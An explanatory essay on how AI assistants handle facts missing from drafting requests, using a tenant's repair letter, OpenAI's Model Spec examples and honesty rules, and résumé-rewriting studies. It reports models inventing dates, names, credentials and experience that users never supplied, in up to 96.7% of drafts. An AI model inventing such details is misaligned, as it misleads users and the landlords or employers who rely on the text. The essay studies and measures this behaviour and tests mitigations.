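# How AI assistants should handle missing facts about the person they are writing for

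## Missing facts in a drafting request and the ways to handle them

AI assistants write letters, résumés, cards and reports that often depend on details only the user knows, such as the date of a phone call or the name of a former manager. Users often leave these details out because they forget or do not realise the text will need them. A missing fact is a detail about the user or their situation that the draft needs and the assistant does not have.

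Suppose a tenant types, "Write a letter to my landlord. The boiler is broken and he has done nothing since I told him." A good letter would give the date the tenant first reported the fault, which the tenant has not mentioned. The assistant has five main options.

- It can invent a date: "I first reported this fault to you on 3 November."
- It can leave a placeholder, a marked blank for the tenant to fill or delete: "I first reported this fault to you on [date]."
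- It can ask a clarifying question before writing: "When did you first tell your landlord about the boiler?"
- It can state an assumption, which means acting on a guess and telling the tenant so. The letter contains "I reported this fault to you last week", and a note above it reads: "I've assumed you told him last week. Let me know if that's wrong."
- It can write around the date, choosing words that do not need it: "I have already reported this fault to you, and the boiler still does not work."

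The date matters because the landlord's liability depends on it. In England and Wales, a landlord is generally not liable for a repair until he has notice of the fault and has then failed to fix it within a reasonable time, as the housing charity Shelter explains in *Requirement to notify landlords about disrepair*. What counts as reasonable varies with the circumstances. The legal information website Advicenow explains in *How to get repairs fixed in your privately rented home* that a tenant without heating can expect a very quick repair in January but may have to wait longer in July. An invented date that is too late therefore makes the landlord seem to have acted faster than he did, and he may contradict one that is too early.

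The Ministry of Justice's *Pre-Action Protocol for Housing Conditions Claims (England)*, which sets out how both sides should behave before a case reaches court, requires the tenant's letter of claim to give details of any earlier notice to the landlord. The landlord can object that he received no notice, and the tenant can request the landlord's records, including notes of conversations. The protocol is fairly lenient about discrepancies that come to light later, provided nobody meant to mislead. A tenant who failed to spot a date the assistant invented would not have meant to mislead, but would still have to explain where the date came from.

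People who write template letters faced this problem long before chatbots, since they cannot know each tenant's dates. Shelter's *Letter template* for chasing a repair uses the placeholder "I contacted you about this on [dates of calls, messages or emails]." Breckland Council's *Letter to Landlord Repairs Stage 1 Template* has a blank for the day the fault started. Advicenow's *Housing repairs letter tool* asks the tenant a series of questions and builds the letter from the answers. There is also a precedent for writing around missing facts. The Ministry of Justice accepts that detailed information is not always available early on, and allows a tenant to send a short letter notifying the landlord of the claim before the full one. A template cannot invent a date for each tenant, because every tenant who copies it gets the same words, but a language model writes for one tenant at a time and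 can produce a specific date as easily as a blank.

All five responses have drawbacks. A question delays the letter, though for a case like this one can estimate whether the delay is worthwhile. A placeholder leaves the tenant to fill in the date, and a tenant in a hurry may send the letter with "[date]" still in it. Writing around the missing date produces a letter that is true and ready to send, but it omits the detail that shows how long the landlord has waited. The drawback of a stated assumption is easier to miss. The note stating it is outside the letter, so once the tenant has pasted the letter into an email, an assumed date looks exactly like an invented one, and the tenant is protected only if they have read the note.

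### Facts, preferences and ambiguous requests

The tenant also did not say how long or how stern the letter should be. These are missing preferences, and an assistant can reasonably fill them with defaults. The right length is whatever the tenant would be happy with, and the tenant may not have thought about it before seeing a draft. More importantly, the tenant can see these choices in the draft and ask for a softer letter if it seems too harsh.

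A default date has neither of these advantages. A middling tone will suit most tenants reasonably well, but a date is wrong for any tenant who didn't phone that day. If the call could equally have been on any of the past thirty days, the assistant's best guess will be wrong twenty-nine times out of thirty. An ordinary-looking date also doesn't show that the assistant chose it.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models gather the information they need to solve a problem, defines missing information precisely. It treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and rules that connect them. The answer is known if every complete assignment of values that fits the rules and the known values gives the same answer. Otherwise the problem is underspecified. If a player in a guessing game knows only that an animal can swim, it could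 be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of additional variables whose values would settle the answer, whatever those values are. In the boiler letter, any date up to today fits what the tenant typed, and the date of the first report would settle the sentence, so *k* is 1 for that sentence. If the letter should also state whether the tenant phoned or wrote, *k* is 2.

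Ambiguity is a separate problem, which Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude from their study. An ambiguous request contains words with two or more distinct readings. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives the example of "seniority", which could mean a person's age, their role in an organisation or the date they joined. Because the ambiguous word appears in the request, the assistant can list its plausible meanings and offer them as options, or even write a version for each. "The boiler is broken" is clear, and an assistant will notice that the date is missing only if it compares what a repairs letter needs with what the tenant supplied.

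Some evidence suggests that this makes gaps more harmful than ambiguities, though it comes from agents (models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps) rather than from drafting. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared tasks with ambiguous instructions to tasks with part of the instructions missing, and found that missing information reduced success more. When the missing part was a constraint, meaning a limit on how the agent should do the job, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions (by 0.5 percentage points), but every completed run failed the checks for that constraint. An invented date in a letter could easily cause the same problem, since the tenant would get a finished letter with no sign that anything was wrong.

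The line between facts and preferences is not always clear. Shelter's follow-up template ends with a warning that the tenant will make a formal complaint if the landlord has not arranged repairs within two weeks. This warning commits the tenant to a course of action, even though including it may look like a choice of tone, so an assistant that adds it by default has made a decision for the tenant. Some missing facts, on the other hand, hardly affect the letter, such as whether the boiler is in the kitchen or the hall.

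*LHAW* (2026), another study of agents, sorts gaps by their consequences. It removed information from tasks, ran agents on the altered tasks, and classed each gap as outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to how the agents behaved and how much their end results differed. A gap is outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without the information. This test suits software tasks, where a program can inspect the end state. It is harder to apply to a letter, because a reader who does not know when the tenant called cannot tell which of two letters has the right date.

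Research on underspecified requests, which leave out information a good result depends on, often groups facts and preferences together. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an unclear goal ("help me work on this text", which might mean translating or summarising it) from absent details, such as the budget in a request to recommend a laptop. A budget can be a fact, if the buyer has a fixed sum, or closer to a preference, if they have only a rough idea that changes once they see the prices. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, does separate preferences such as format and depth from limits of time or place. These results are relevant to the boiler letter, but they show how models handle gaps in general, and a model that sensibly picks a default format may be making a serious mistake when it picks a date the same way.

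### Why drafting differs from answering questions

The answer to a factual question usually exists somewhere outside the conversation, where the user or a researcher grading the assistant can look it up. General knowledge can also make up for missing details. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a medical test that starts with an incomplete description of the patient, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly without getting any more information. A model can learn from textbooks which symptoms tend to occur together, but it can't learn from them what day a particular tenant called their landlord.

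A drafted letter also goes out under the user's name, to someone who will act on it. The landlord reads "I first reported this fault to you on 3 November" as the tenant's own statement. If the date is wrong, only the tenant can catch it before the letter is sent. The landlord may later discover the error from his own records, but by then it is the tenant's mistake, and he may doubt the parts of the letter that are true.

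Organisations that receive complaints have begun to warn about errors that AI tools introduce. Pye (2026) reports in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* that guidance for patients of British general practitioners warns that AI tools can add untrue details to a complaint, and that the practice may then have to phone the patient to check, which delays its reply. The practice has few other ways to check, because the patient is the one person who was there. Londonwide LMCs' *Complaints and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) template text*, which practices can adapt for their own patients, contains a similar warning. Ceredigion County Council in Wales now tells residents to verify AI-generated text before they submit it, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*. The council's own examples, however, are of laws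 that do not apply in Wales, which its officers can catch without the resident's help. None of these bodies has published a count of invented personal details, so counts have to come from experiments, such as the study of rewritten résumés in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026).

All this leaves the checking to the user, who has to notice the detail before they can correct it. Advicenow encourages tenants to reread a finished letter and consider whether it covers everything they want to say. This is good advice for a letter the tenant wrote, where the likely fault is an omission, but it works less well on an assistant's draft, because a letter with an invented date doesn't seem to be missing anything. *Using AI to help write your complaint* (2026), from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the health service and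 government departments in the UK, addresses the risk more directly. It advises people to check the text against their own experience and suggests a prompt that includes the instruction "Do not add or invent new facts." This may well help, but only people who already know that assistants invent things will think to look for such a prompt.

The same page also recommends placeholders for privacy. It advises people to type "[the nurse]" instead of a name, to keep personal information away from the AI company, and to put the real details into the complaint form themselves. An assistant should leave such a placeholder as it is, because the user knows the fact and has chosen to withhold it. Asking for it would be unwelcome, and inventing a name would be worse.

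### How developers train assistants

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which makes it fluent and gives it a large stock of plausible dates, names and job titles. They then train it on example requests paired with good responses. If the example letters are nearly all complete, the model learns to complete letters. Developers also use preference data, in which raters, who may be people or other models, compare two or more responses to the same request, and they train the assistant to favour the kind of response the raters preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check or from a second model that has learned to predict what raters like. Questions are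 hard to score because they are only useful once somebody answers them, so researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that holds the hidden facts and replies in place of a person. These methods favour invention only if the examples contain it or the raters or the reward favour it. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers rely mostly on single exchanges and on rewards for direct answers, which in effect penalises a model for stopping to ask. Raters are poorly placed to correct this bias in a case like the boiler letter, because they are not the tenant and cannot tell that 3 November is wrong, and the letter with a date looks more finished than the one with a blank.

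## What developers tell their assistants to do: the Valentine's card example

Developers also write rules for how their assistants should behave and train them to follow those rules. OpenAI (2025), the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Many of the rules come with short sample conversations, in which OpenAI labels some replies compliant and others violations. In one sample, the user asks for help with a draft but gives almost no personal details: "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband."

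In the approved reply, the assistant only asks what the user has in mind, whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mix, and whether there are memories or qualities of the husband to mention. The rejected reply is a finished card. It begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" and continues for two sentences about beautiful moments, a shared journey and the challenges the couple have faced. OpenAI's reason is that "a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation."

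The rejected card has a placeholder for the name and describes the couple's memories only in general terms. It invents very little, since almost any married couple has had some beautiful moments and some challenges. But it could have come from anybody, and a Valentine's card serves little purpose without personal details. Wording the text to avoid a missing fact works much better in the boiler letter, because the landlord still learns that the boiler is broken and that he has to fix it.

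The request has only one sensible reading, so "underspecified" would be more accurate than "ambiguous", which is how OpenAI describes it. The approved reply asks for facts as well as a preference about tone. Only the tone can safely be left to a default, so if the assistant asks just one question, it should ask about memories.

### The guideline behind the example

The example comes from a guideline on when to ask, guess or state an assumption. Before asking, the assistant should look for the missing fact in the conversation or in trusted sources, for instance by searching the user's files or the web. If it is still unsure, it should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It can then ask, state an assumption, make an informed guess and proceed, take a cautious step that is easy to undo, suggest what information would improve the result, or combine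 these.

OpenAI gives reasons both for asking and for assuming. Trivial questions waste the user's time and attention, and it is often better to make an assumption the user can correct. But a wrong assumption may lead to a poor answer or an irreversible action, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. OpenAI says the assistant should typically attempt the task and mention what other information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available. Where possible, the assistant should ask its questions and start work at the same time.

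This rule is deliberately weak. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and "guideline" is the lowest rank that still counts as an instruction. A user can override a guideline through context alone. Someone who types "quick, I'm standing in the card shop, anything will do" has overridden the preference for questions. Honesty, which bears on invented details, has a higher rank that only an explicit instruction can override.

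### Does the card fit the advice to attempt the task?

It fits only loosely. A wrong assumption about a Valentine's card does little harm, because the user will read the draft and can throw it away. The exception for tasks that are too ambiguous or difficult with the information available may still apply, depending on what the user wants. The assistant can write an ordinary card immediately, but writing skill alone isn't enough to produce one that could only be to this husband.

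OpenAI seems to assume the user wants a personal card, which is reasonable, since shops sell generic ones. But this doesn't explain why the assistant should write nothing. It could offer two or three lines and ask for a memory to build the next version around. A user who wanted something personal would have to reply anyway, so the short draft adds only a few seconds of reading, and a user who was happy with a generic card would already have one. This would also follow the advice to ask and start work at the same time.

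OpenAI approves this pattern elsewhere in the same document. When a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the assistant supplies one and then offers to produce more relevant figures if the user describes the article. The card example includes no reply that does both, only a draft that asks nothing and a list of questions.

One reason to hold the draft back is that a user who sees a passable card may accept it and never think of the holiday or the joke that would have made it better. This worry is plausible, but the guideline doesn't mention it. The most defensible reading of the example is that the assistant should not stop at a generic card, since a rule that personal writing always needs questions first would contradict the advice around it.

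The boiler letter is an easier case because the assistant has enough information to write most of it. It can leave "[date]" in the sentence about the first report and include a note above the letter asking the tenant when they told the landlord. The tenant can answer the question or fill in the blank. Inventing a date would save the tenant one short reply but risk sending the landlord a false statement.

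### How OpenAI treats other kinds of gap

The guideline's other examples concern questions, code and images rather than letters, but they show how much the right response depends on what is missing.

| Request | What is missing | Approved reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Valentine's card to a husband | Tone and memories | Questions, with no draft | A generic card with a blank for the name |
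| Popular colleges in Rochester | Which Rochester | Colleges in New York's Rochester, with an invitation to correct the guess | "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" |
| The roster of the Giants | Which team | A question naming three teams, or an answer that relies on a remembered favourite team | The San Francisco roster, with nothing to support the choice |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code in the reply | Where the code will run | Code with the assumption in a comment | A question about where the code will run |
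| Questions to ask a nurse before a procedure | The nurse's gender | "You should ask your nurse" | "You should ask her" |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photo | The name on the label | A request for the name | A guess that it is ibuprofen, or a flat refusal |

Rochester and the Giants each have a few possible meanings, but OpenAI rejects asking which Rochester the user means and rejects guessing which Giants. The reason is probably how often the guess would be right. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people asking about Rochester mean the city in Minnesota. If the assistant asked which city they meant, all ten would have to write another message, but if it guessed and invited correction, only one would. If three teams called the Giants were equally likely, a guess would give two people in three a long list of the wrong players.

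Even for the Giants, guessing still takes slightly fewer messages than asking by this arithmetic, so the case for asking there is weaker than OpenAI's labels suggest. OpenAI's heading for the example also allows a comprehensive answer, which would presumably cover all three teams. But the arithmetic also depends on the user noticing a wrong guess. A baseball fan will certainly notice a list of American footballers, but a tenant may well overlook a wrong date in the middle of a letter.

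In the code example, the developer's software may be processing the reply, so a question could break the program. The assistant assumes that the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and says so in a comment on the first line. The comment stays with the code when someone copies it and doesn't affect how it runs. Stating an assumption is riskier in a letter, because a note inside the draft would go to the recipient unless the user deleted it.

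The nurse example comes closest to writing around a missing fact. The assistant doesn't know whether the nurse is a man or a woman, so it picks a sentence that works either way, and the user loses nothing. In its section on accuracy, OpenAI similarly tells the assistant to omit a detail it is uncertain about if the detail is not essential. The date in the boiler letter is a harder case, because the sentence works without it but leaving it out weakens the letter.

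The pill bottle example is the closest to a case of making up a fact. Ibuprofen is a plausible guess because it is a common drug, just as 3 November is a plausible date, and in both cases the user has the information in front of them or can find it. OpenAI rejects both guessing and replying "I can't answer that", because the assistant can ask for the drug's name.

### What has changed since October 2025

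All these examples come from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has updated the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The update of 18 August 2026 revised the guidance on relationships between teenagers and the assistant, clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, removed outdated advice for older models, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes for these two updates list no change to the guideline on clarifying questions, but both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not itemise, so the August wording may differ slightly.

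The next update, on 29 October 2026, was much larger. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of the document's detailed style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

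OpenAI seems to have kept its approach to missing information when it updated its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. By his account, the model should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are so obvious that a model learns nothing from them about difficult cases. The Valentine's card example has the opposite fault, since a sensible reader of the guideline could defend a reply that OpenAI left out.

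### What OpenAI's own tests measure

A written rule shows what a developer wants, but models may not follow it. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how the company measures the difference in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They used 596 short conversations to test 225 requirements, covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a short description of what a compliant reply must do. Researchers wrote the conversations and rubrics with help from models, and at least one researcher reviewed each of them.

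A model called GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. The researchers collect five scores for each reply and count it as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the results, 87%.

None of these figures measures how often a model asks when it should, so an assistant could score 87% overall and still invent dates in most of the letters it writes. Guo and Wolfe report results by the main sections of the Model Spec and give no separate score for the guideline on clarifying questions. Such a score would be based on very few conversations, because the test set averages fewer than three per requirement. They describe the test set as a low-resolution view, made up mostly of simple everyday requests, and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

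The method would suit missing facts quite well, though, because a grader can check for unsupported details much more easily than for false ones. It cannot verify when a tenant called the landlord, but it can check whether the tenant supplied a date. A rubric could therefore require that the letter not say when the problem was first reported unless the user gave a date.

### Is an invented detail a lie?

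OpenAI tells its models that, by default, they should not mislead the user, the developer or third parties. It distinguishes lies of commission, which are intentionally untrue statements, from lies of omission, which withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A draft letter complicates this, because the assistant writes the words but the user sends them as their own.

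An invented date in a tenant's letter, such as "I first reported this fault to you on 3 November", is closer to a lie of omission than one of commission. The assistant doesn't know that the date is false, only that nothing supports it. But a tenant who reads the letter will probably assume that the date came from something they typed or from a file, and would check it if they knew the assistant had made it up. The assistant should also be forthright about anything a reasonable user would find surprising or consequential, and an invented date in a letter about a legal duty is clearly both.

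The satire example shows when an assistant may make up a fact. The user asks for "official government statistics" for a humorous article, and the assistant makes up an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI approves, reasoning that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The user asked for fiction and knows the number is false, and readers of satire don't expect real statistics either. The tenant, however, didn't ask for a made-up date and doesn't know the assistant supplied one, and the landlord has every reason to treat it as fact.

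The letter is unacceptable even if the assistant invented the date by mistake, without trying to deceive anyone. A separate rule requires factual claims to be accurate, except where a reasonable user would not expect truth, as in creative writing or role-play. An undisclosed invented date therefore breaks the honesty rule if the assistant can tell that nothing supports it, and the accuracy rule if it can't. Both rules rank too high for context alone to override, so a request to make the letter "complete" or "convincing" does not permit invention.

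The same reasoning applies to the Valentine's card, except that nobody expects a line like "your love is a guiding light" to be literally true. But the husband would know whether a line about a weekend in Lisbon was true. The user would probably catch a false one before he did, so it is less dangerous than the date in the letter.

If the tenant types "make up a date", the invented date no longer deceives the tenant, but it still deceives the landlord. OpenAI lets explicit instructions override its default rule against lying, and in one of its examples a chatbot called Fred follows a developer's instruction to hide which model it runs on. The same override would permit the tenant's request, though OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may still break its usage policies.

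Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reaches a similar result through slightly different reasoning. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, applies honesty standards to sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Writing a requested persuasive essay does not count as lying, even if Claude would not endorse the argument. By that standard, a sentence in the tenant's letter is the tenant's assertion. But Anthropic also tells Claude there not to create false impressions in the people it talks to, and presenting an invented date as the tenant's own information does that. If Claude says the date is a guess, it does not mislead the tenant, though the landlord could still receive a false date.

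Anthropic has been more direct about whether to answer or ask first. System prompts are standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. In those it published for Claude in late 2025, Anthropic tells the model to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question at a time. The reply OpenAI approves for the Valentine's card follows neither instruction, since it contains three questions and no card.

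OpenAI also ranks possible answers to factual questions, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking helps compare the options for a draft. An invented date is usually a confident wrong answer, a stated assumption is a hedged answer that may be right or wrong, and a placeholder is no answer. If nothing narrows down the date, a stated assumption will almost always be wrong and will usually rank below a placeholder. If the tenant wrote "I told him when I got back from holiday on Sunday", a stated assumption that the tenant made the report on Sunday or soon after is much more likely to be right, and may be better than a blank. Some tools that draft police reports already leave blanks for the officer to fill.

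### Filling gaps from memory and stored files

Many assistants can now remember earlier conversations or search a user's files, which can remove the need to guess or ask. If the tenant's first report was an email, the assistant may be able to find it and use the real date. The 2025 Model Spec encourages this and sometimes goes further. In one of its examples, a user wants a resignation letter for the next day, and OpenAI approves a reply that delays the draft because the user had earlier mentioned saving for a home. That fact is useful in the conversation with the user but would be out of place in a letter to the employer. The 2026 version makes this distinction explicit. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes its example, in which a woman who has told the model about her pregnancy asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurant, and the draft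 must not mention the pregnancy.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the rules in more detail. The model should not use a stored fact merely because it is available, and should consider whether the fact is out of date, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive. Under these rules, an assistant writing the boiler letter can use the date on an email the tenant sent, but should check with the tenant before using a date it inferred from a passing remark about the cold. It also should not use an old conversation to fill in a placeholder that the user typed for privacy, such as "[the nurse]" in a complaint.

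## Résumé rewriting: how often models invent facts about the applicant

Résumé rewriting is a good way to measure how often models invent personal details, because researchers can check the new version line by line against the applicant's original. A job advert may ask for something the original doesn't mention, such as a certificate. Adding it would make the applicant look more suitable, but only the applicant knows whether they hold it.

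In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Hiroko Takano used résumé rewriting to count unsupported claims, meaning details in the finished draft that have no basis in the original. The software worked in three stages. A model rewrote a résumé to suit a job advert, wrote practice interview questions based on the new version, and then commented on the candidate's answers. An invention in the first stage can therefore spread to the others, and a candidate might rehearse answers about a certificate they never earned. The published results cover only the first stage.

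### Claim sheets, absence lists and traps

Takano used ten synthetic résumés, each with a claim sheet that breaks the résumé into numbered facts and labels each by type, such as skill, credential or figure. Each résumé also has an absence list of plausible details that it doesn't contain, such as a certification, a language level or design software like Figma. The claim sheet shows whether the model kept or changed the original facts, and the absence list makes some likely inventions easy to spot.

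Each résumé came with two job adverts. The applicant met about 75% of the requirements in one and about 45% in the other. Every advert also contained a trap, a requirement that nothing in the résumé suggested the applicant met. Takano made sure that no advert mentioned certain other items on the absence lists, so if one appeared in a draft, the model had added it unprompted.

The experiment compared three conditions:

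- The model received an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade invention.
- The model received the same prompt with strict rules against adding unsupported facts, upgrading qualifiers, recasting experience from one field as another, or covering up gaps.
- The model received the ordinary prompt, and a human reviewer then corrected the draft against the claim sheet.

Three repetitions of each combination made 180 runs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. No applicant was available to answer questions, so the model had to either leave each gap or fill it.

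Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked every draft against the claim sheet and absence list. Takano chose a different company's model for this because models tend to favour their own writing. In a hand check of 20 drafts, Gemini was right about whether the draft contained any invention in 18. The disagreements were over borderline embellishments, so the totals are more reliable than the verdict on any single phrase.

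### What the model added

With the ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 drafts contained at least one unsupported claim.

| Condition | Drafts with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per draft | Fit to the job (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 | 4.88 |
| Prompt forbidding additions | 50.0% | 0.92 | 4.55 |
| Ordinary prompt, before human review | 96.7% | 6.88 | not reported |
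| The same drafts after human review | 75.0% | 2.82 | 4.75 |

More than half of the unsupported claims under the ordinary prompt (237 of 408) were new statements with no basis in the résumé. Another 81 altered a real detail, for instance by enlarging a role or a figure, and 57 were items from the absence lists. The remaining 33 were invented identity details and dropped qualifiers. Changing "basic Spanish" to "Spanish", for example, implies a higher level of skill than the applicant stated.

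The identity details are the clearest case of a missing fact. Takano had left names and contact details off the résumés for privacy. A human editor would probably have typed "[Name]" at the top, but six of the 60 drafts had a fictional name instead. An applicant is likely to notice the wrong name, but could much more easily miss an extra line about managing suppliers.

The adverts strongly influenced what the model invented. In the drafts that later went to the human reviewer, the model claimed that the applicant met the trap requirement 47% of the time. The traps worked best when they were close to the applicant's real experience. For example, the model might say that someone who had worked in marketing had experience of "employer branding" (promoting a company to potential recruits). This kind of invention is hard to judge from outside, because a real marketer might well have done some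 of that work, and the model could have found out only by asking.

The model seems to make more unsupported claims about people who have worked in two fields. Four of the résumés combined two specialties, and these averaged 7.92 unsupported claims per draft, against 6.12 for the other six. The model often blended the two careers. It gave a designer who also did some programming the title "Design Engineer", and it described a German lawyer's legal work as leading translation and localisation programmes. Changes to roles and their scope rose from 12 in 12 drafts for the closest pair of fields to 36 in 12 drafts for the most distant pair. There was only one résumé at each distance, though, so something else about the lawyer's résumé could explain the difference.

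Takano also ran the ordinary prompt once for each résumé and advert on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. It still invented something in 18 of 20 drafts (90%). It averaged 4.65 unsupported claims per draft, about a third fewer than before, and fell for only about one trap in ten. It invented no names, but twenty drafts are too few to show that it never would. A model that invents a name in one draft out of ten would invent none in twenty drafts about 12% of the time.

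### Telling the model not to invent

The strict prompt took little effort to add and cut unsupported claims by 86%, from 6.80 to 0.92 per draft. The drafts contained no invented names or dropped qualifiers. The model also stopped adding absence-list items that the advert hadn't asked for, and it claimed to meet the trap requirement in only 5% of drafts.

Even so, half the drafts still contained an unsupported claim. Most of the remaining unsupported claims (40 of about 55) were new statements, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden. One likely reason is that rewriting always involves some change, and the model has to decide when a livelier description becomes a new fact. For example, the model may treat changing "weekly reports" to "weekly reports to senior management" as a rewording, although an employer would learn something new from it.

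The 50% figure is also less certain than the fall in the average. When a draft contains only one doubtful phrase, one borderline verdict decides whether the draft counts as affected. In the hand check, the judge and the human disagreed on two of the five drafts from this condition. The judge was wrong about one and the human about the other.

Drafts written under the strict prompt kept 99.2% of the applicant's real claims, slightly more than the 97.6% kept under the ordinary prompt. The model could therefore leave out most of the inventions without dropping more of the real claims.

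### What a human reviewer caught

In the third condition, a reviewer checked each draft in a fixed order, starting with numbers and credentials and ending with the requirements in the advert. The reviewer could correct facts but not improve the writing or add anything, and stopped after two to two and a half hours to limit fatigue.

| Type of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Share removed |
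|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items from the absence list | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered facts | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New unsupported statements | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The reviewer caught every invented name but missed nearly half of the plausible additions, which makes sense because a name stands out on a résumé that never had one. To catch a plausible addition, the reviewer has to check the claim sheet and notice that the claim is missing. A dropped "basic" is also hard to spot because the sentence still reads well without it.

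The perfect score for names comes from only six cases. A reviewer who normally caught two invented names in three would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The result for traps is more convincing because there were more of them. The share of drafts that claimed to meet the trap requirement fell from 47% to 2%, probably because the reviewer finished by going through the advert's requirements one by one. That step didn't cover absence-list items that the advert hadn't mentioned, and these fell much less, from 0.35 to 0.21 per draft.

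Of the 58 drafts that needed correction, only 14 had no unsupported claims left after review. One draft had no unsupported claims before review but contained one afterwards. The reviewer approved one draft without editing it. Takano disclosed this and kept the draft in the results.

All these figures describe one reviewer, Takano. Someone else might catch more or fewer errors, and Takano designed the experiment and so knew what kinds to expect. Takano also checked the judge by hand, including on four of the drafts Takano had reviewed. Takano suggests that the results are a lower bound on what review can achieve, because software could highlight every change and flag missing qualifiers. For ordinary job seekers, however, they may be closer to an upper bound, because few applicants will have a claim sheet and a fixed order of checks, although they know their own history better than any reviewer.

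Nobody has tested the strict prompt and the human review together on these résumés. If the reviewer removed the same share of each type of unsupported claim as before, a rough estimate is that about 0.4 per draft would remain. With far less to correct, the reviewer might make each check more carefully, or might be tempted to assume the draft is fine.

### Automatic checks and their blind spots

Software can do some of this checking, but it finds only the errors its designers anticipated. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) ran 25 synthetic résumés through three smaller models, using five job adverts designed to get the models to add things. They sorted the errors into four kinds and wrote a simple detector for each.

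| Kind of error | Example | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology too new for the job | Software released in 2022 in a job that ended in 2021 | 7 | 20 | 19 |
| Technology from the wrong provider | An Amazon data service becomes a Microsoft one | 55 | 106 | 88 |
| Lost content | Eight bullet points become four or five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented content | A company the applicant never worked for | 0 | 8 | 4 |
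| Average per résumé | | 2.48 | 5.36 | 4.44 |

These counts come from models with no safeguards against inventing facts, set to choose words with as little randomness as possible. With more randomness, GPT-4.1-nano averaged between 1.72 and 2.12 errors per résumé, but the results varied so much between résumés that the apparent improvement may not be real.

One synthetic applicant was a software intern who had spent three months using basic Python tools and had no experience of cloud computing (renting computing services from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft). When the job advert asked for cloud skills, all three models added them to the résumé. Another résumé described a bank analyst's job from 2017 to 2019, and one model added work with vector databases for searching text by meaning, although Indukuri and Agrawal date that technology to 2022.

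Cloud services account for 79–89% of the errors in the table, partly because of what the detectors were able to detect. The cloud detector recognises 257 services, while the detector for invented content checks only whether a company name or job title has changed. It would miss an invented certificate or a made-up claim to have cut costs by 30%, and it would probably have missed most of the new statements that Takano counted. The two studies' averages are therefore not comparable, and the smaller numbers here don't show that these models invent less.

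Indukuri and Agrawal then added five safeguards. In the prompt, they instructed the model not to change employers, education or certifications, and listed the release dates of various technologies. Other software checked for new cloud providers and counted bullet points, and a second model reviewed the result. With all five safeguards, detected errors fell to between 0.04 and 0.24 per résumé.

Part of this fall follows from how the study counts errors. The protective software compares the cloud providers in the original job description with those in the rewritten one, and restores the original text if it finds a new provider. The researchers then counted errors by running the same comparison on the restored text. This second check couldn't find any errors because the software had already undone every one it could detect. Both checks would miss any name that wasn't on the list of services.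 Indukuri and Agrawal point this out, and say the most urgent next step is an independent check of the same drafts.

The fall in anachronisms is better evidence because the prompt gave the model release dates, but the model could still fail to follow them, and sometimes did. Anachronisms fell by 50–95%, with the smallest improvement when the model's word choice was most random.

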